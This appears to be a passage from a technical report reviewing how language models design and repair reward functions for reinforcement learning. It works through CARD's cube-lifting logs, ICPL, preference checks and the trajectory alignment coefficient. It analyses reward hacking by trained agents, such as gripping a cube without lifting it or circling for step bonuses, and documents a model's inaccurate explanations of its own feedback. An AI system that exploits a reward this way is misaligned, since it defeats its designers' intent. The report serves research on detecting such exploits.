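A vision-language model, which takes images or video as well as text, could watch the episodes instead. Li and colleagues tried this by having GPT-4V describe the last frames of a failed episode and giving the description to the Analyzer. GPT-4V described the player as looking at the lava from different angles, "probably searching for a safe way" past it. An agent that looked away only to escape a penalty might well get the same favorable description, since the prompt asked GPT-4V to describe the scene but didn't ask it to look for faults.

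The prompt in *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (2025) is better suited to diagnosis. It lists the reward terms and their weights, and includes an instruction to critically analyze a video of a simulated muscle-driven body. The vision model can then connect an odd movement to a term that might be rewarding it, which Li and colleagues' Analyzer could not do. A language model uses the critique to revise the code. *VIRAL* (2025) also uses a vision-language model to refine reward functions, for tasks in Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated environments. If agents improved after such a revision, that would not show that the critique was correct, for the same reasons as with numerical feedback.

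*VLAW* (2026) checks the visual judgements themselves. It uses a small vision-language model to judge from 16 frames of an episode whether the robot succeeded. When the model simply answered yes or no, it accepted a non-negligible number of failures. Counting an episode as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 let far fewer failures through on 40 hand-labelled episodes. The stricter threshold may also reject some real successes, but accepting failures is the more serious error for detecting exploitation, because an agent that grips a drawer handle indefinitely can look as if it is about to succeed.

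Training on failures seems to help models judge episodes. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) fine-tuned vision-language models on successful and failed episodes to judge which of two states shows more progress. Accuracy improved substantially, especially at telling success from failure. When the fine-tuned models chose between possible futures predicted by a video model, the robot's average success rate rose by 11% on real-world tasks and 5.9% in simulation. However, choosing a robot's next move is easier than finding the fault in a reward function, because the model doesn't have to explain why one option is worse.

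Visual judgements can also depend on the task's wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines vision-language reward models that give the same episode conflicting rewards when the instruction is paraphrased. Someone using such a model to review recordings could phrase the instruction in several ways and distrust a verdict that changes.

The risk is greater when the visual judgement is the reward, because training then pushes the agent towards any behaviour the model wrongly judges successful. *CriticHack* (2026) evaluates visual rewards under this kind of optimisation. A model that only reviews recordings after training avoids most of this pressure, but a designer that keeps revising until the model judges the agent successful could still end up with an agent that only looks successful.

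## Checking that successes score above failures (preference feedback)

A reward function is code, so a program can run it on old episodes without training a new agent. When the designer revises the reward function, CARD produces preference feedback by re-scoring stored episodes with the new code and checking whether the successes score higher than the failures. This check, which Sun and colleagues call Trajectory Preference Evaluation, tests the reward function alone, whereas a training log or a video shows the combined result of the reward function and the learning algorithm.

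### How the check works

CARD trains an agent on the first reward function without any check, because it has no stored episodes yet. It then stores the episodes that it collects for trajectory feedback, with a label for success or failure on each, and adds more whenever it trains again. For an episode τ with |τ| steps, the score under the new reward function r is

A(τ) = (1/|τ|) Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ),

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and γ is the discount factor. Sun and colleagues call r order-preserving if

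min A(τ⁺) > max A(τ⁻),

where τ⁺ ranges over the stored successes and τ⁻ over the stored failures. The lowest-scoring success has to beat the highest-scoring failure. They divide by length because an episode often ends as soon as the agent completes the task. A failure lasts until the time limit, so it may collect more reward in total simply by going on longer.

The working version is more lenient. The program passes the reward function if more than 80% of successes have a higher average than failures. Sun and colleagues don't say whether a success has to average higher than every failure or only some.

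CARD's published logs also depart from the formula, because they divide the undiscounted return by the length. CARD trains its cube-lifting agents with a discount factor of 0.85, at which a bonus of 1,000 on step 104 would add less than 0.0001 to the discounted sum. The formula as written would therefore give almost no weight to a reward for finishing the task. The undiscounted average is more sensible, and CARD appears to have used it, judging by the logs.

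If the revision passes, CARD trains an agent on it and gives the designer process and trajectory feedback. If it fails, CARD skips training and gives the designer the share of successes that scored above failures. It also gives a counterexample, made up of a success with a low average and a failure with a higher one. Each comes with its return, its length and a sample of its steps. In the published cube-lifting run, two revisions in a row failed the check.

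### What the check can catch, and what it needs

Sun and colleagues took between half an hour and about four hours to train an agent, depending on the task. Re-scoring a few hundred stored episodes should take far less time. The same code always gives the same scores on the same episodes, so an unlucky random seed can't cause a failed check, though it can cause success to fall between two training runs.

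Suppose a revision raises the grasping bonus so much that episodes in which the agent keeps gripping the cube without lifting it outscore episodes in which it lifts the cube. The check would reveal this before CARD trained anything on the new code. Of everything in CARD, this check comes closest to detecting harmful revisions, though the language model still has to work out why the order is wrong.

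The check needs the environment to label successes, and the store must contain at least one success and one failure. On a hard task the first agent may never succeed, leaving nothing to compare. Sun and colleagues don't explain what CARD does in that case. A person could supply a demonstration, but CARD is meant to work without human help.

A reward function can pass the check even if an agent can't learn from it. A sparse reward passes perfectly, because every failure averages 0 and every success averages more. A revision can also pass after shrinking a useful bonus so much that an agent can't learn from it.

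The check also can't catch an exploit that doesn't appear in the stored episodes. For example, the Minecraft agent looked away from lava to escape a penalty. Episodes from before the penalty would have shown deaths in lava but probably not this trick, so a penalty that lowered the score of those deaths would have looked like an improvement. If episodes with the trick are later stored as failures, the check can catch later versions of the reward function that reward it, as a regression test catches the return of a known bug.

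The 0.8 threshold can also let through an exploitable reward function. Suppose the program compares every success with every failure, and 7 of the 40 stored failures exploit the new reward function and outscore every success. If the successes beat the other 33 failures, they win 82.5% of the comparisons and the function passes, though the strict definition would have rejected it. Training searches for whatever scores highest, so the model can learn to fail if training finds even one way of failing that outscores success.

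### Why a high average is not enough

Even the strict definition has a gap, because an agent is trained to maximise its return, not its average reward per step. Suppose a successful episode earns 0.6 per step for 50 steps and then ends, while a failed one earns 0.3 per step for 200 steps. (The numbers and arithmetic were made up for this report and do not come from Sun and colleagues.) A constant reward of r for n steps has a discounted return of r(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which gives the following results.

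| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 50 steps | 200 steps |
| Average reward per step | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Return without discounting | 30 | 60 |
| Return with a discount factor of 0.99 | 23.7 | 26.0 |

The success has twice the failure's average, so the reward function passes the check. It also passes, by 0.47 to 0.13, when the averages include discounting, as in the formula. But the failure has the higher return, so training favours it over the success. An agent that completes the task gives up the reward it could have collected in the remaining 150 steps.

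The severity of this problem depends on the discount factor. At 0.95, the returns are about 11.1 for the success and 6.0 for the failure, so training favours success. CARD uses 0.99 on one of its two sets of robot tasks, and 0.95 or 0.85 on the other.

Subtracting 0.5 from the reward at every step reverses the agent's incentive without changing the gap between the plain averages. The success now averages 0.1 and the failure −0.2, a difference of 0.3 as before. But the discounted returns become about 4 and −17, so training strongly favours success.

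The check can also reject a good reward function for the same reason. For example, a reward of −1 per step until the task is finished encourages speed. A 50-step success returns −50 and a 200-step failure returns −200, so the agent does better by succeeding. But both episodes average −1 per step, so the reward function fails the check, which requires the success to average strictly higher.

The remedy is to compare discounted returns, using the discount factor from training. Sun and colleagues avoid returns because long failures can build up reward through their length alone. But an agent in training builds up reward the same way, so if a long failure has a higher return than a success, the reward function has a fault that the designer needs to know about. The fault may be easy to fix. In the example, a bonus of 4 on the last step of the success would raise its return to about 26.1, just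 above that of the failure.

### People who choose between behaviours

A success label doesn't distinguish better successes from worse ones, but a person can, and can also compare two failures. In *ICPL* (In-Context Preference Learning), a system first released in October 2024, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had people choose between behaviours and gave their choices to a language model that writes reward functions.

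In each of five rounds, the model writes six reward functions that run without errors. A program trains an agent on each, and a person watches the six videos and picks the best and the worst. The model then receives the reward functions behind those two videos, with the values of their terms during training. It also receives a record of how the terms changed for the best function of every earlier round. A second language model describes how the code changed from one round's best function to the next. The model writing the reward functions never sees a score for the task.

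Yu and colleagues count each comparison of two videos as one query. Finding the best of six videos takes five queries and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four, so each round takes nine and five rounds take 45. Choosing among the five winners at the end takes four more, for a total of 49.

They first tested ICPL with a program that stood in for people and always chose the reward functions with the highest and lowest task scores. The nine tasks, which Eureka also used, ranged from balancing a pole to turning an object with a robot hand. The table compares ICPL's scores on five of them with those of three alternatives. One is conventional preference learning, which trains a neural network to predict the reward from comparisons, and the table gives the best of three such methods. The last column is for 30 reward functions, as many as ICPL produces, that the language model wrote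 without feedback.

| Task | ICPL, 49 queries | Conventional preference learning, 15,000 queries | Eureka | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, four-legged "ant" | 12.04 | 8.54 | 10.86 | 9.35 |
| Running, humanoid | 9.23 | 6.16 | 9.06 | 8.31 |
| Opening a cabinet | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Turning an object, Shadow hand | 13.23 | 0.32 | 11.53 | 9.48 |
| Turning an object, Allegro hand | 25.03 | 0.28 | 25.25 | 23.88 |

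Eureka had the task scores themselves, and Yu and colleagues adjusted it to produce six working functions per round. ICPL did about as well, so on these tasks knowing which attempts were best and worst seems nearly as useful to the model as knowing their exact scores. However, the simulated person never made a mistake, and each figure is the best of five experiments whose results varied a lot.

The comparison without feedback shows that extra attempts don't explain ICPL's lead on the ant and the Shadow hand. It doesn't show that the model diagnosed any faults, since ICPL also builds each round on the best function so far. Removing parts of the feedback gave uneven results. Without the reward traces, the score on a task where a four-legged robot follows commands fell from −0.007 to −0.387 (0 is perfect). Removing the traces, the code differences and the bad example together lowered the cabinet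 score from 1.00 to 0.51 but slightly raised the Shadow hand score, to 13.66. Yu and colleagues conclude that most of the components are useful, but with this much variation it is hard to tell which ones.

Five volunteers then replaced the simulated chooser on five tasks. With their choices, the ant scored 11.14 and the Shadow hand 10.74, both above the score without feedback and below the score with simulated choices. However, the trials with volunteers used GPT-4o, while the simulated ones used an older version of GPT-4, and the figures without feedback match those from the older model's experiments. Some of the improvement over no feedback may therefore come from the newer model. Yu and colleagues left out the task with the four-legged robot because people couldn't tell from the videos whether it was following its commands.

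The most interesting trial for reward hacking had no task score. The aim was to make a humanoid jump like a real person, but the agents often lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. This got them off the ground, so a success label based on height would have counted it as a jump. In the first round, the volunteer instead chose a humanoid that seemed to be attempting a jump with both legs but never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping. Of 20 other people, 17 preferred this jump to the best result without feedback.

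With labels based on height, CARD's check would have done the opposite, requiring the one-legged jump to score above the failed attempt with two legs. A person's preferences can correct a poor measure of success, but only if the person notices the fault. The person doesn't have to explain it, so the model has to infer from the chosen code and its training record what made one behaviour better. Yu and colleagues suggest that written reasons might guide the model more efficiently.

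### Preferences supplied by a language model

People had to wait several hours between rounds of ICPL while new agents trained, and conventional preference learning needs thousands of choices. A language model could make these choices instead. *Beyond Human Preferences* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two small grid worlds. A program summarised each episode in words, including whether the agent reached the goal, how long it took and any important events. A language model chose the better of two summaries, or called them equal, and its choices trained a separate reward predictor.

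In a task where the agent has to unlock a door with a key, agents trained on the predicted reward converged after about 50,000 steps, less than half the number needed with the original reward. The method also helped on a task with a strip of lava, where a hand-made shaped reward could do worse than the original. But these results depended heavily on the summaries. If a summary already includes success and any falls into lava, the model hardly has to judge the behaviour, so the result is little evidence of whether it could recognise an exploit.

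Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) set a much harder test in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*. They gave GPT-4o-mini the coordinates from two short segments of a robot's movement and asked which was better for the task. They compared its answers with those of a "scripted teacher", a program that always prefers the segment with the higher predefined reward. On a button-pressing task, the two agreed on only 58.2% of pairs, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

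Many of these pairs came from an agent that had barely begun to learn. In such a pair, one arm might drift upwards and the other backwards, with neither getting near the button. Tu and colleagues call this query ambiguity. The scripted teacher picks a winner even when the difference in reward is tiny, so some of the disagreements may not be real mistakes by the language model.

They improved agreement to 64.8% by asking about each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and discarding the pair if the preference changed. In their full system, 34% to 38% of pairs failed this test, depending on the task. The test takes only one extra query per pair and finds labels that depend on the order in which the options appear, but it can't find a mistake that the model makes both times.

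Tu and colleagues also had the model write an imaginary sequence of positions that achieved the goal better than the preferred segment, and used the pair as extra training data for the reward. Agreement with the teacher rose to 72.3% on the button task because the agent had improved and its episodes differed more clearly, not because the model had become a better judge. The labels are therefore least reliable early in training, when a designer might most want help. The larger GPT-4o agreed with the teacher more often on a drawer task and declared more ties, but it cost about 20 times as much.

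Labels of this quality would not work well in CARD's check. If 72% were correct, a flawless reward function would agree with 72% of them and fail the 0.8 threshold. Telling a success from a failure is probably easier than ranking two early failures, and current models may do much better than GPT-4o-mini. But anyone who replaced the environment's labels with a model's preferences would first need to measure the model's accuracy and set the threshold based on it.

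### Measuring agreement with a ranking

CARD's check produces a share of successes that score higher, which makes no use of differences in quality among successes or among failures. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a finer measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of episodes, and a program ranks them again by their returns under the reward function. The coefficient is

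σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)),

where P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order and Q the number that they put in opposite orders. X₀ counts the pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ those tied only in the person's ranking. The formula is a standard statistic called Kendall's tau-b. It gives 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

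In their example, a self-driving car earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who is safe 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks this driver above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked than accept a 10% chance of a crash. Safe driving, parking, crashing and the risky driver form six pairs, and the reward function disagrees with most people on one of them. The coefficient is the number of agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

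Because the coefficient uses discounted returns, it would count the pair with returns of 23.7 and 26.0 as a disagreement, which CARD's check misses. Muslimani and colleagues also prove that potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged when the compared episodes start from the same distribution of states. Over an unlimited time horizon, the shaping adds the same constant to the expected return of every behaviour. CARD's averages lack this invariance because dividing by length makes a constant count four times as much in a 50-step episode as in a 200-step one.

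The coefficient also misses exploits that nobody has seen yet. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using a varied set of episodes, and generated theirs with agents partly trained on different reward functions. CARD could do the same, since episodes that exploit one reward function may expose a weakness in another. Ranking more episodes takes more human time, but in Muslimani and colleagues' small grid world, coefficients from 12 episodes correlated highly with those from 1,200.

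In a test of the coefficient, 11 people with reinforcement learning experience chose between two reward functions for an agent that must find food and water. They chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time from the code alone, 93% with the coefficient, and 95% when a plot of the two rankings was also added. With the coefficient, their average rating of the mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. They also took about half as long, but this difference was not statistically significant.

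These results probably overstate how useful the coefficient is. The "expert" ranking was based on the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry, and the same measure later determined which reward function was better. A real expert's ranking would match the outcome less closely. The low success rate without help is still informative, because 55% of the participants did no better than chance even though they had the code and could look through the ranked episodes.

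*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) set a more realistic task. Eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights in the reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft has to land on a pad between two flags. All of them could see the returns of both episodes in each pair and which one the expert preferred. Six also saw the coefficient, updated after every change. Agents trained on this group's final reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were very small and the results varied widely, but the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042).

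Both groups could have worked out how many pairs their weights ordered correctly, so the benefit seems to come from having a single number to improve. This suggests that a language model might also do better with a summary than with a long list of returns, though the study didn't test language models. Participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it, so it didn't shorten the work much. It also doesn't identify the faulty reward term. Muslimani and colleagues leave that to future work.

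They also trained a reward model to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient directly. With 148 of the expert's preferences, agents trained on this model landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% when the reward model was trained the usual way, though the difference could be due to chance. Agents trained on the environment's own reward function landed there 100% of the time, so agreement with the available preferences was not enough to recover a fully effective reward.

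The smooth version limits the influence of any one pair, so a few badly wrong labels can't dominate training. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in an idealised limit, random errors don't change which reward function is best, provided the label on every pair is more likely to be right than wrong. Preferences from a language model may not meet this condition. For example, a model that always prefers smooth movement would choose a robot arm that glides past the button over one that moves jerkily towards it, and would repeat this mistake on every such pair.

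## A worked example with four reward functions for lifting a cube

Sun and colleagues published most of the dialogue from one CARD run, so readers can check the model's explanations against the numbers it received. The task was to pick up a cube and lift it by 0.2 metres. The model wrote a reward function and revised it three times, once after process and trajectory feedback and twice after its code failed the preference check. The published logs are abridged, so the model saw many lines that readers can't. The calculations below are this report's own and use only the published code and figures, except where another source is given.

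All four reward functions add up the same four terms. Two are penalties, one for the distance between the gripper and the cube and one for the size of the robot's action. The other two reward the agent for grasping the cube and for lifting it. In function 1, the lifting term is 1.0 on every step the cube is at or above the goal height. In the other three, it is proportional to the cube's height above its resting position.

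| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, per metre | −0.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Action, per unit of size | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Grasping, per step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Lifting, per step | 1.0 at the goal height | 2.0 per metre | 10.0 per metre | 5.0 per metre |
| Lifting reward at 0.2 m (calculated) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Result in the dialogue | Agent trained, no successes | Failed the check | Failed the check | None shown |

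Sun and colleagues also print function 3 separately as an example of CARD's designs for this task, although it is one of the two functions that failed the check.

### Round 1: the agent grasps the cube but doesn't lift it

After 192,000 training steps on function 1, the success rate was 0%, the lifting term was 0 and the grasping term averaged 77.25 per episode. The grasping reward is 0.5 per step, so the agent held the cube for about 154 of the 200 steps. It held the cube even more consistently by the end of training, when the lowest return among the evaluation episodes was 84.7. An episode with no lifting reward needs at least 170 grasping steps to reach that return.

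The model described this correctly. It wrote that the agent never completed the task, that grasping was the only term adding to the reward, and that the agent seemed to have learned to grasp reliably. (The log has an error that its printed reply doesn't mention. The four terms add up to 64.34, but the stated total is 48.52.)

Its explanations were worse. One was that the agent might not be consistently reducing its distance from the cube, and the model quadrupled the distance penalty in response. But the gripper was already reaching the cube. The distance term totalled −3.06, and dividing that by the weight of −0.5 and by 200 steps gives an average distance of about 3 centimetres, including the approach at the start of each episode.

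The model also suggested that the action penalty might be too small compared with the grasping reward, which could lead the agent to grasp without lifting. The penalty was small, at about 0.05 per step, but this doesn't explain the failure, because lifting takes movement and a larger penalty on movement would discourage it. The mistaken explanation did no harm, since the model left the penalty's weight unchanged in its code.

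The most useful change was to the lifting term. Function 1 gave the agent nothing for raising the cube part of the way, whereas function 2 rewarded every centimetre. The model's comment that the new weight would make lifting "more significant than the grasp reward" was wrong, because a cube at 0.2 metres earns 0.4 per step for lifting and 0.5 for grasping. The two would be equal at 0.25 metres, which is above the goal. This mistake matters less than it might seem, because the agent keeps its grasping reward while it lifts, so lifting only has to add to that reward. At 0.2 metres, the agent earns 0.9 per step in total.

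A more serious problem is what happens when the agent succeeds. A successful episode later in the dialogue lasts 104 steps instead of 200, which suggests that success ends the episode. If this also happens in training, an agent that completes the lift under function 1 gains 1.0 and gives up all its future grasping reward. With CARD's discount factor of 0.85 for this task, and ignoring the time limit, that future reward is worth

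0.5 × 0.85 / (1 − 0.85) ≈ 2.8.

On this assumption, the agent earned more in total under function 1 by holding the cube than it would have by completing the lift, so it was exploiting the reward function. If episodes continue after success, the agent could have earned 1.5 per step by keeping the cube at the goal height, and it probably didn't because it hadn't explored enough. The model's printed reply doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

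The distinction matters for the repair because rewarding partial lifts helps the agent explore but doesn't make finishing worthwhile. Functions 2 to 4 have no success bonus. Suppose an agent holds the cube just below the goal height. The table shows the future reward it would give up by finishing, calculated with the same discount factor and without the two penalties.

| | Reward per step just below the goal | Future reward lost by finishing |
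|---|---|---|
| Function 2 | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| Function 3 | 2.5 | 14.2 |
| Function 4 | 1.2 | 6.8 |

An agent trained on any of these three functions might therefore learn to stop just short of success. This isn't certain, because an agent that is still learning may overshoot and succeed by accident, and the dialogue doesn't include an agent trained on any of them. The model raised the lifting weight to encourage success, but this also increases the reward an agent loses by finishing. A one-time bonus for success larger than that loss would remove the problem.

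### Round 2: a negative average explained by positive rewards

Functions 2 and 3 failed the preference check, so CARD did not train an agent on either. The table gives the scores of the counterexample the model received after each failure.

| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 104 steps | 200 steps |
| Return under function 2 | −170.08 | −33.37 |
| Average per step under function 2 | −1.635 | −0.167 |
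| Return under function 3 | −85.04 | −15.37 |
| Average per step under function 3 | −0.818 | −0.077 |

In its reply about function 2, the model wrote that the failed episode "consistently receives a slightly positive reward throughout". Positive rewards can't add up to −33.37. The model had been given the average, and it described the return as negative in the same sentence.

It attributed the successful episode's low return to negative rewards that accumulated in the early steps. Sun and colleagues print only the first of that episode's 104 steps, which had a reward of −0.22. If every step had received that reward, the return would have been about −23. The average step was more than seven times worse than the first, although the rewards should improve as the gripper approaches the cube.

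The returns imply that the gripper was, on average, too far from the cube to lift it. Text2Reward's prompt for the same simulator describes an action as seven numbers between −1 and 1, so its size can't exceed √7, or about 2.65. If CARD used the same robot controls, the action penalty under function 2 was at most 0.26 per step. The distance penalty must then account for at least the remaining 1.37, which at a weight of −2.0 means an average distance of at least 69 centimetres. Any grasping or lifting reward in the episode would make that distance larger.

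The model concluded that the penalties might be too harsh, which fits the returns. It halved both penalties and multiplied the lifting weight by five. Its printed reply doesn't mention that it had quadrupled the distance penalty in the previous round, although that change was an obvious possible cause of the problem.

### Round 3: exactly half the return

Function 3 changed the successful episode's return from −170.0785593882203 to −85.03927969411015, which is half the old return to the last printed digit. This exact halving makes it practically certain that both figures belong to the same episode, and it shows which reward terms were active.

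For one episode, let D be the sum of the distances at every step, A the sum of the action sizes, H the sum of the cube's heights above its resting position, and G the number of grasping steps. The two returns are then

function 2: −2D − 0.1A + 2H + 0.5G = −170.08  
function 3: −D − 0.05A + 10H + 0.5G = −85.04.

Halving the first equation and subtracting it from the second removes D and A, because the model had halved both penalties. What remains is

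9H + 0.25G = 0.

Neither H nor G can be negative, so both are zero. According to the scores, the agent never grasped or raised the cube in this successful episode. A single grasping step would have made the new return differ from half the old return by 0.25.

The model wrote that the agent received a high lifting reward at the end of this episode. It made a similar claim in round 2, where it attributed the low score to a lifting reward too small to offset the penalties. But raising the lifting weight from 2 to 10 did not change the episode's score, because the weight was multiplied by zero. The model could have inferred this from the dialogue, which contained both versions of the code and both returns.

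The same calculation for the failed episode gives

9H + 0.25G = −15.37 + 16.69 ≈ 1.31.

If the cube never rose, G is at most 5.3, so the agent grasped the cube on at most five of the 200 steps. This assumes that the model saw the same failed episode in both rounds, which is less certain than it is for the successful one. Every failure lasts 200 steps, so matching lengths don't show that the episodes are the same. But CARD trained no new agent between the rounds, so it was probably choosing from the same stored episodes.

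The model wrote that the failed episode consistently received a grasping reward that outweighed the penalties. By the calculation above, five grasping steps would have earned 2.5, while the penalties came to about 18. The episode's return alone rules out the claim, because it would have been positive if the rewards had outweighed the penalties.

The model also misdescribed its own code. It proposed to reward the cube's height gradually, "rather than a large reward only at the goal height". Only function 1 had that fault, and the model had corrected it two revisions earlier. A comment in function 4 says that the lifting multiplier has increased, but it fell from 10 to 5. (The grasping weight fell by more, from 0.5 to 0.2, so lifting did gain slightly relative to grasping.)

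### What may have gone wrong with the scores

The cube must rise in a successful lift, so either the scores or the success label is probably wrong. CARD may have re-scored its stored episodes incorrectly. The reward functions take only the action and read the positions of the gripper and cube from the simulator, so a program has to restore the simulator to each stored state before scoring it. If the program instead replayed the old actions with the cube in a new position, the gripper might miss the cube. The scores would then contain no grasping or lifting reward, even if the original episode had succeeded. This explanation would fit the figures, but nothing in the published logs confirms it.

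The rest of the dialogue gives another reason to doubt the scores. Assuming no evaluation episode earned a lifting reward after training on function 1, the agent held the cube for at least 170 steps in every one. Yet the failed episode that CARD later re-scored contains at most five grasping steps. It is also unclear where the successful episode came from. The model had described the success rate as consistently 0%, and CARD trained no agent on function 2. A 104-step episode that ended when the cube reached the goal height could have earned at most 53 under function 1, but the lowest evaluation return was 84.7. The successful episode may have come from an earlier evaluation, or from a stage that Sun and colleagues left out of the published dialogue.

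The printed steps may explain some of the model's mistakes. In round 1, the first step of the episode with the highest return has a distance term of −0.07, an action term of −0.16 and a total of −0.22. The first steps of the success and the failure in round 2 have the same values. Function 2 quadrupled the distance penalty, so the same starting position should have given a distance term of about −0.28.

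Perhaps CARD re-scored the returns but printed the step-by-step rewards that it had stored under function 1. An agent that grasped the cube under function 1 earned roughly 0.4 per step after penalties, so the failure would indeed have shown a slightly positive reward throughout. The success would have shown a lifting reward only at the end, since function 1 gave none below the goal height. If so, the model's descriptions of the steps were accurate but missed that the step rewards couldn't add up to the returns printed beside them. Alternatively, Sun and colleagues may have reused a sample line when they shortened the logs, in which case the stored rewards wouldn't explain the model's descriptions.

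### Detection, diagnosis and repair

In round 1, the model recognised that the agent was collecting a grasping reward without completing the task. This was easy to detect because the log showed a 0% success rate beside the grasping total. In rounds 2 and 3, the preference check detected the problem, so the model only had to explain it.

The faulty scores accidentally gave the model a harder test. In its printed replies, the model doesn't point out that a successful lift shouldn't have such a low return, or that positive rewards can't produce a negative total. CARD's prompt does little to encourage the model to question the log. Researchers could test whether current models notice such errors by corrupting the returns in some logs, leaving others intact, and telling the model that it may answer that the data are inconsistent.

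The model noticed that the agent grasped the cube without lifting it, but gave two poor reasons for this, the distance from the cube and the small action penalty. Its clearest description of exploitation came in round 3, when it suggested that failed episodes accumulate reward "simply by grasping the cube without completing the task". This description fits the agent from round 1 very well, but not the returns the model was explaining. An evaluator who checked only whether the explanation was plausible would probably have marked it correct.

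The dialogue also offers indirect evidence on CARD's claim that a model that can see its history can immediately notice negative optimisation. The evidence is indirect because CARD trained no agent on functions 2 and 3, so it never found out whether the revisions reduced success. But the model had evidence that its revised code ranked episodes badly, and in the printed replies it never traces this to a particular earlier change. It changed the distance weight from −0.5 to −2.0, then to −1.0 and back to −0.5, apparently without remarking that it had returned to the original value.

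Rewarding partial lifts was probably an improvement, but the model may not have needed the feedback to think of it. Sun and colleagues print a reward function that Text2Reward generated for the same task without any feedback. It already penalises the cube's distance from the goal height at every step, so each centimetre of lifting improves the reward.

The last revision would not have corrected the counterexample. By the equations above, the successful episode averages about −0.4 under function 4 and the failed one between −0.03 and −0.04, if the failure is the same episode in both rounds. The gap is smaller than before mainly because the model halved the distance penalty again. Cutting the grasping reward, which the model blamed for the failure's higher score, lowers that score by at most 0.0075 per step. Function 1 would also have put this pair in the wrong order, so if the re-scoring was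 faulty, the model was adjusting the reward weights to fix a problem the weights hadn't caused. The dialogue doesn't show whether function 4 could still teach an agent to lift the cube, because it ends before CARD trains one.

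## Does naming the failure help more than showing the numbers?

CARD gives the designer mostly numbers. It comes close to naming a fault only in its preference feedback, where it tells the designer that its new code scores a failed episode above a successful one.

Sun and colleagues tested CARD on 12 robot tasks from Meta-World and ManiSkill2, two collections of simulated manipulation tasks. They report that agents trained on CARD's reward functions did about as well as or better than agents trained on expert-written ones on 10 tasks, including three where they did better. These totals don't show how much the feedback helped, since the model's first reward function may already be good on the easier tasks.

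Performance drops when one kind of feedback is removed, which is more direct evidence on this question. But removing preference feedback probably changes more than the information the model receives. Without the preference check, every version of the reward function presumably goes straight to training, so the model loses the counterexamples and gains extra training logs.

Sun and colleagues most likely used the five random seeds behind CARD's plots to repeat the agent's training, not the writing of the reward code. The published cube-lifting dialogue is a single sequence of revisions, and three queries are too few for five dialogues unless they are counted per dialogue. If they repeated only the training, each result rests on one dialogue, and a lucky or unlucky draft could produce the whole difference.

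In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang and colleagues found that the choice of reward function had little effect in their simulated robot tasks, so drafting a good one by luck matters less there. On a two-joint arm, the choice accounted for only 19% of the variance, though the 95% interval runs from 0 to 70%.

CARD's most suggestive evidence for specific feedback is the door-unlocking task, where only the revision after preference feedback worked. The check had correctly rejected the previous revision. But the successful revision was also the model's third attempt, so it may have succeeded by chance. If each attempt had a 50% chance of working regardless of feedback, two failures followed by a success would be as likely as any other sequence of three results.

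### Failure types and the rules that name them

Wang and colleagues tested much more directly whether naming the failure helps. They first examined reward functions that a language model wrote in one attempt from a basic prompt, and sorted the failures into three types. The warnings after each probe run cover two of these types.

| Failure type | What goes wrong | Rule that triggers a warning |
|---|---|---|
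| Reward flooding | A bonus on every step outweighs the reward for finishing | Mean reward above 0.5 and success below 20% |
| Misread interface | The code gets the action numbers wrong or reads undocumented fields | None |
| Weak shaping | The bonuses are too small to guide learning | Mean reward below 0.1 and success below 10% |

Another rule is meant to detect success that has stopped improving, but it needs more than 1,000 episodes. The usual probe has 500, so the rule never triggers in the main experiments. The first two types were common and the third was rare. A language model that sorted the reward functions agreed with the researchers on 32 of the 34 it assigned to the two common types, but on only 71.4% across all categories. Weak shaping is hard to tell apart from an agent that failed to learn.

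The clearest case of flooding came from DoorKey-8×8, where one function gave 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles, and about 5% of its episodes succeeded. A rough calculation shows why. Reaching the goal earns at most 1 and ends the episode. With the discount factor of 0.99 that they used, an agent that moves forward on two steps out of three and never stops collects

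0.02 × ⅔ / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 1.3,

ignoring the time limit. Circling therefore pays better than finishing.

Under this function, an agent needs only about 25 forward steps per episode to earn a mean reward above 0.5. An untrained agent choosing at random among the seven actions would take that many forward steps in about 175 steps, so the warning could appear before the agent had learned anything.

These warnings contain no new information about the run. A program computes them from the mean reward and the success rate, which are both already in the prompt, so a model that knew the rules could work out the warnings itself. If the warnings help, they do so by helping the model interpret the numbers, since they can mark a combination of values as bad and name the problem.

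### Results for the full loop

The main experiments used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Each of the ten seeds had its own reward function, so the spread includes chance differences in both how the reward functions were written and how training went. The table gives the average success rate over the last 100 training episodes. In KeyCorridor, the agent has to find a key in one room and use it to reach an object locked in another.

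| Task | No shaping | One attempt | Full loop | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
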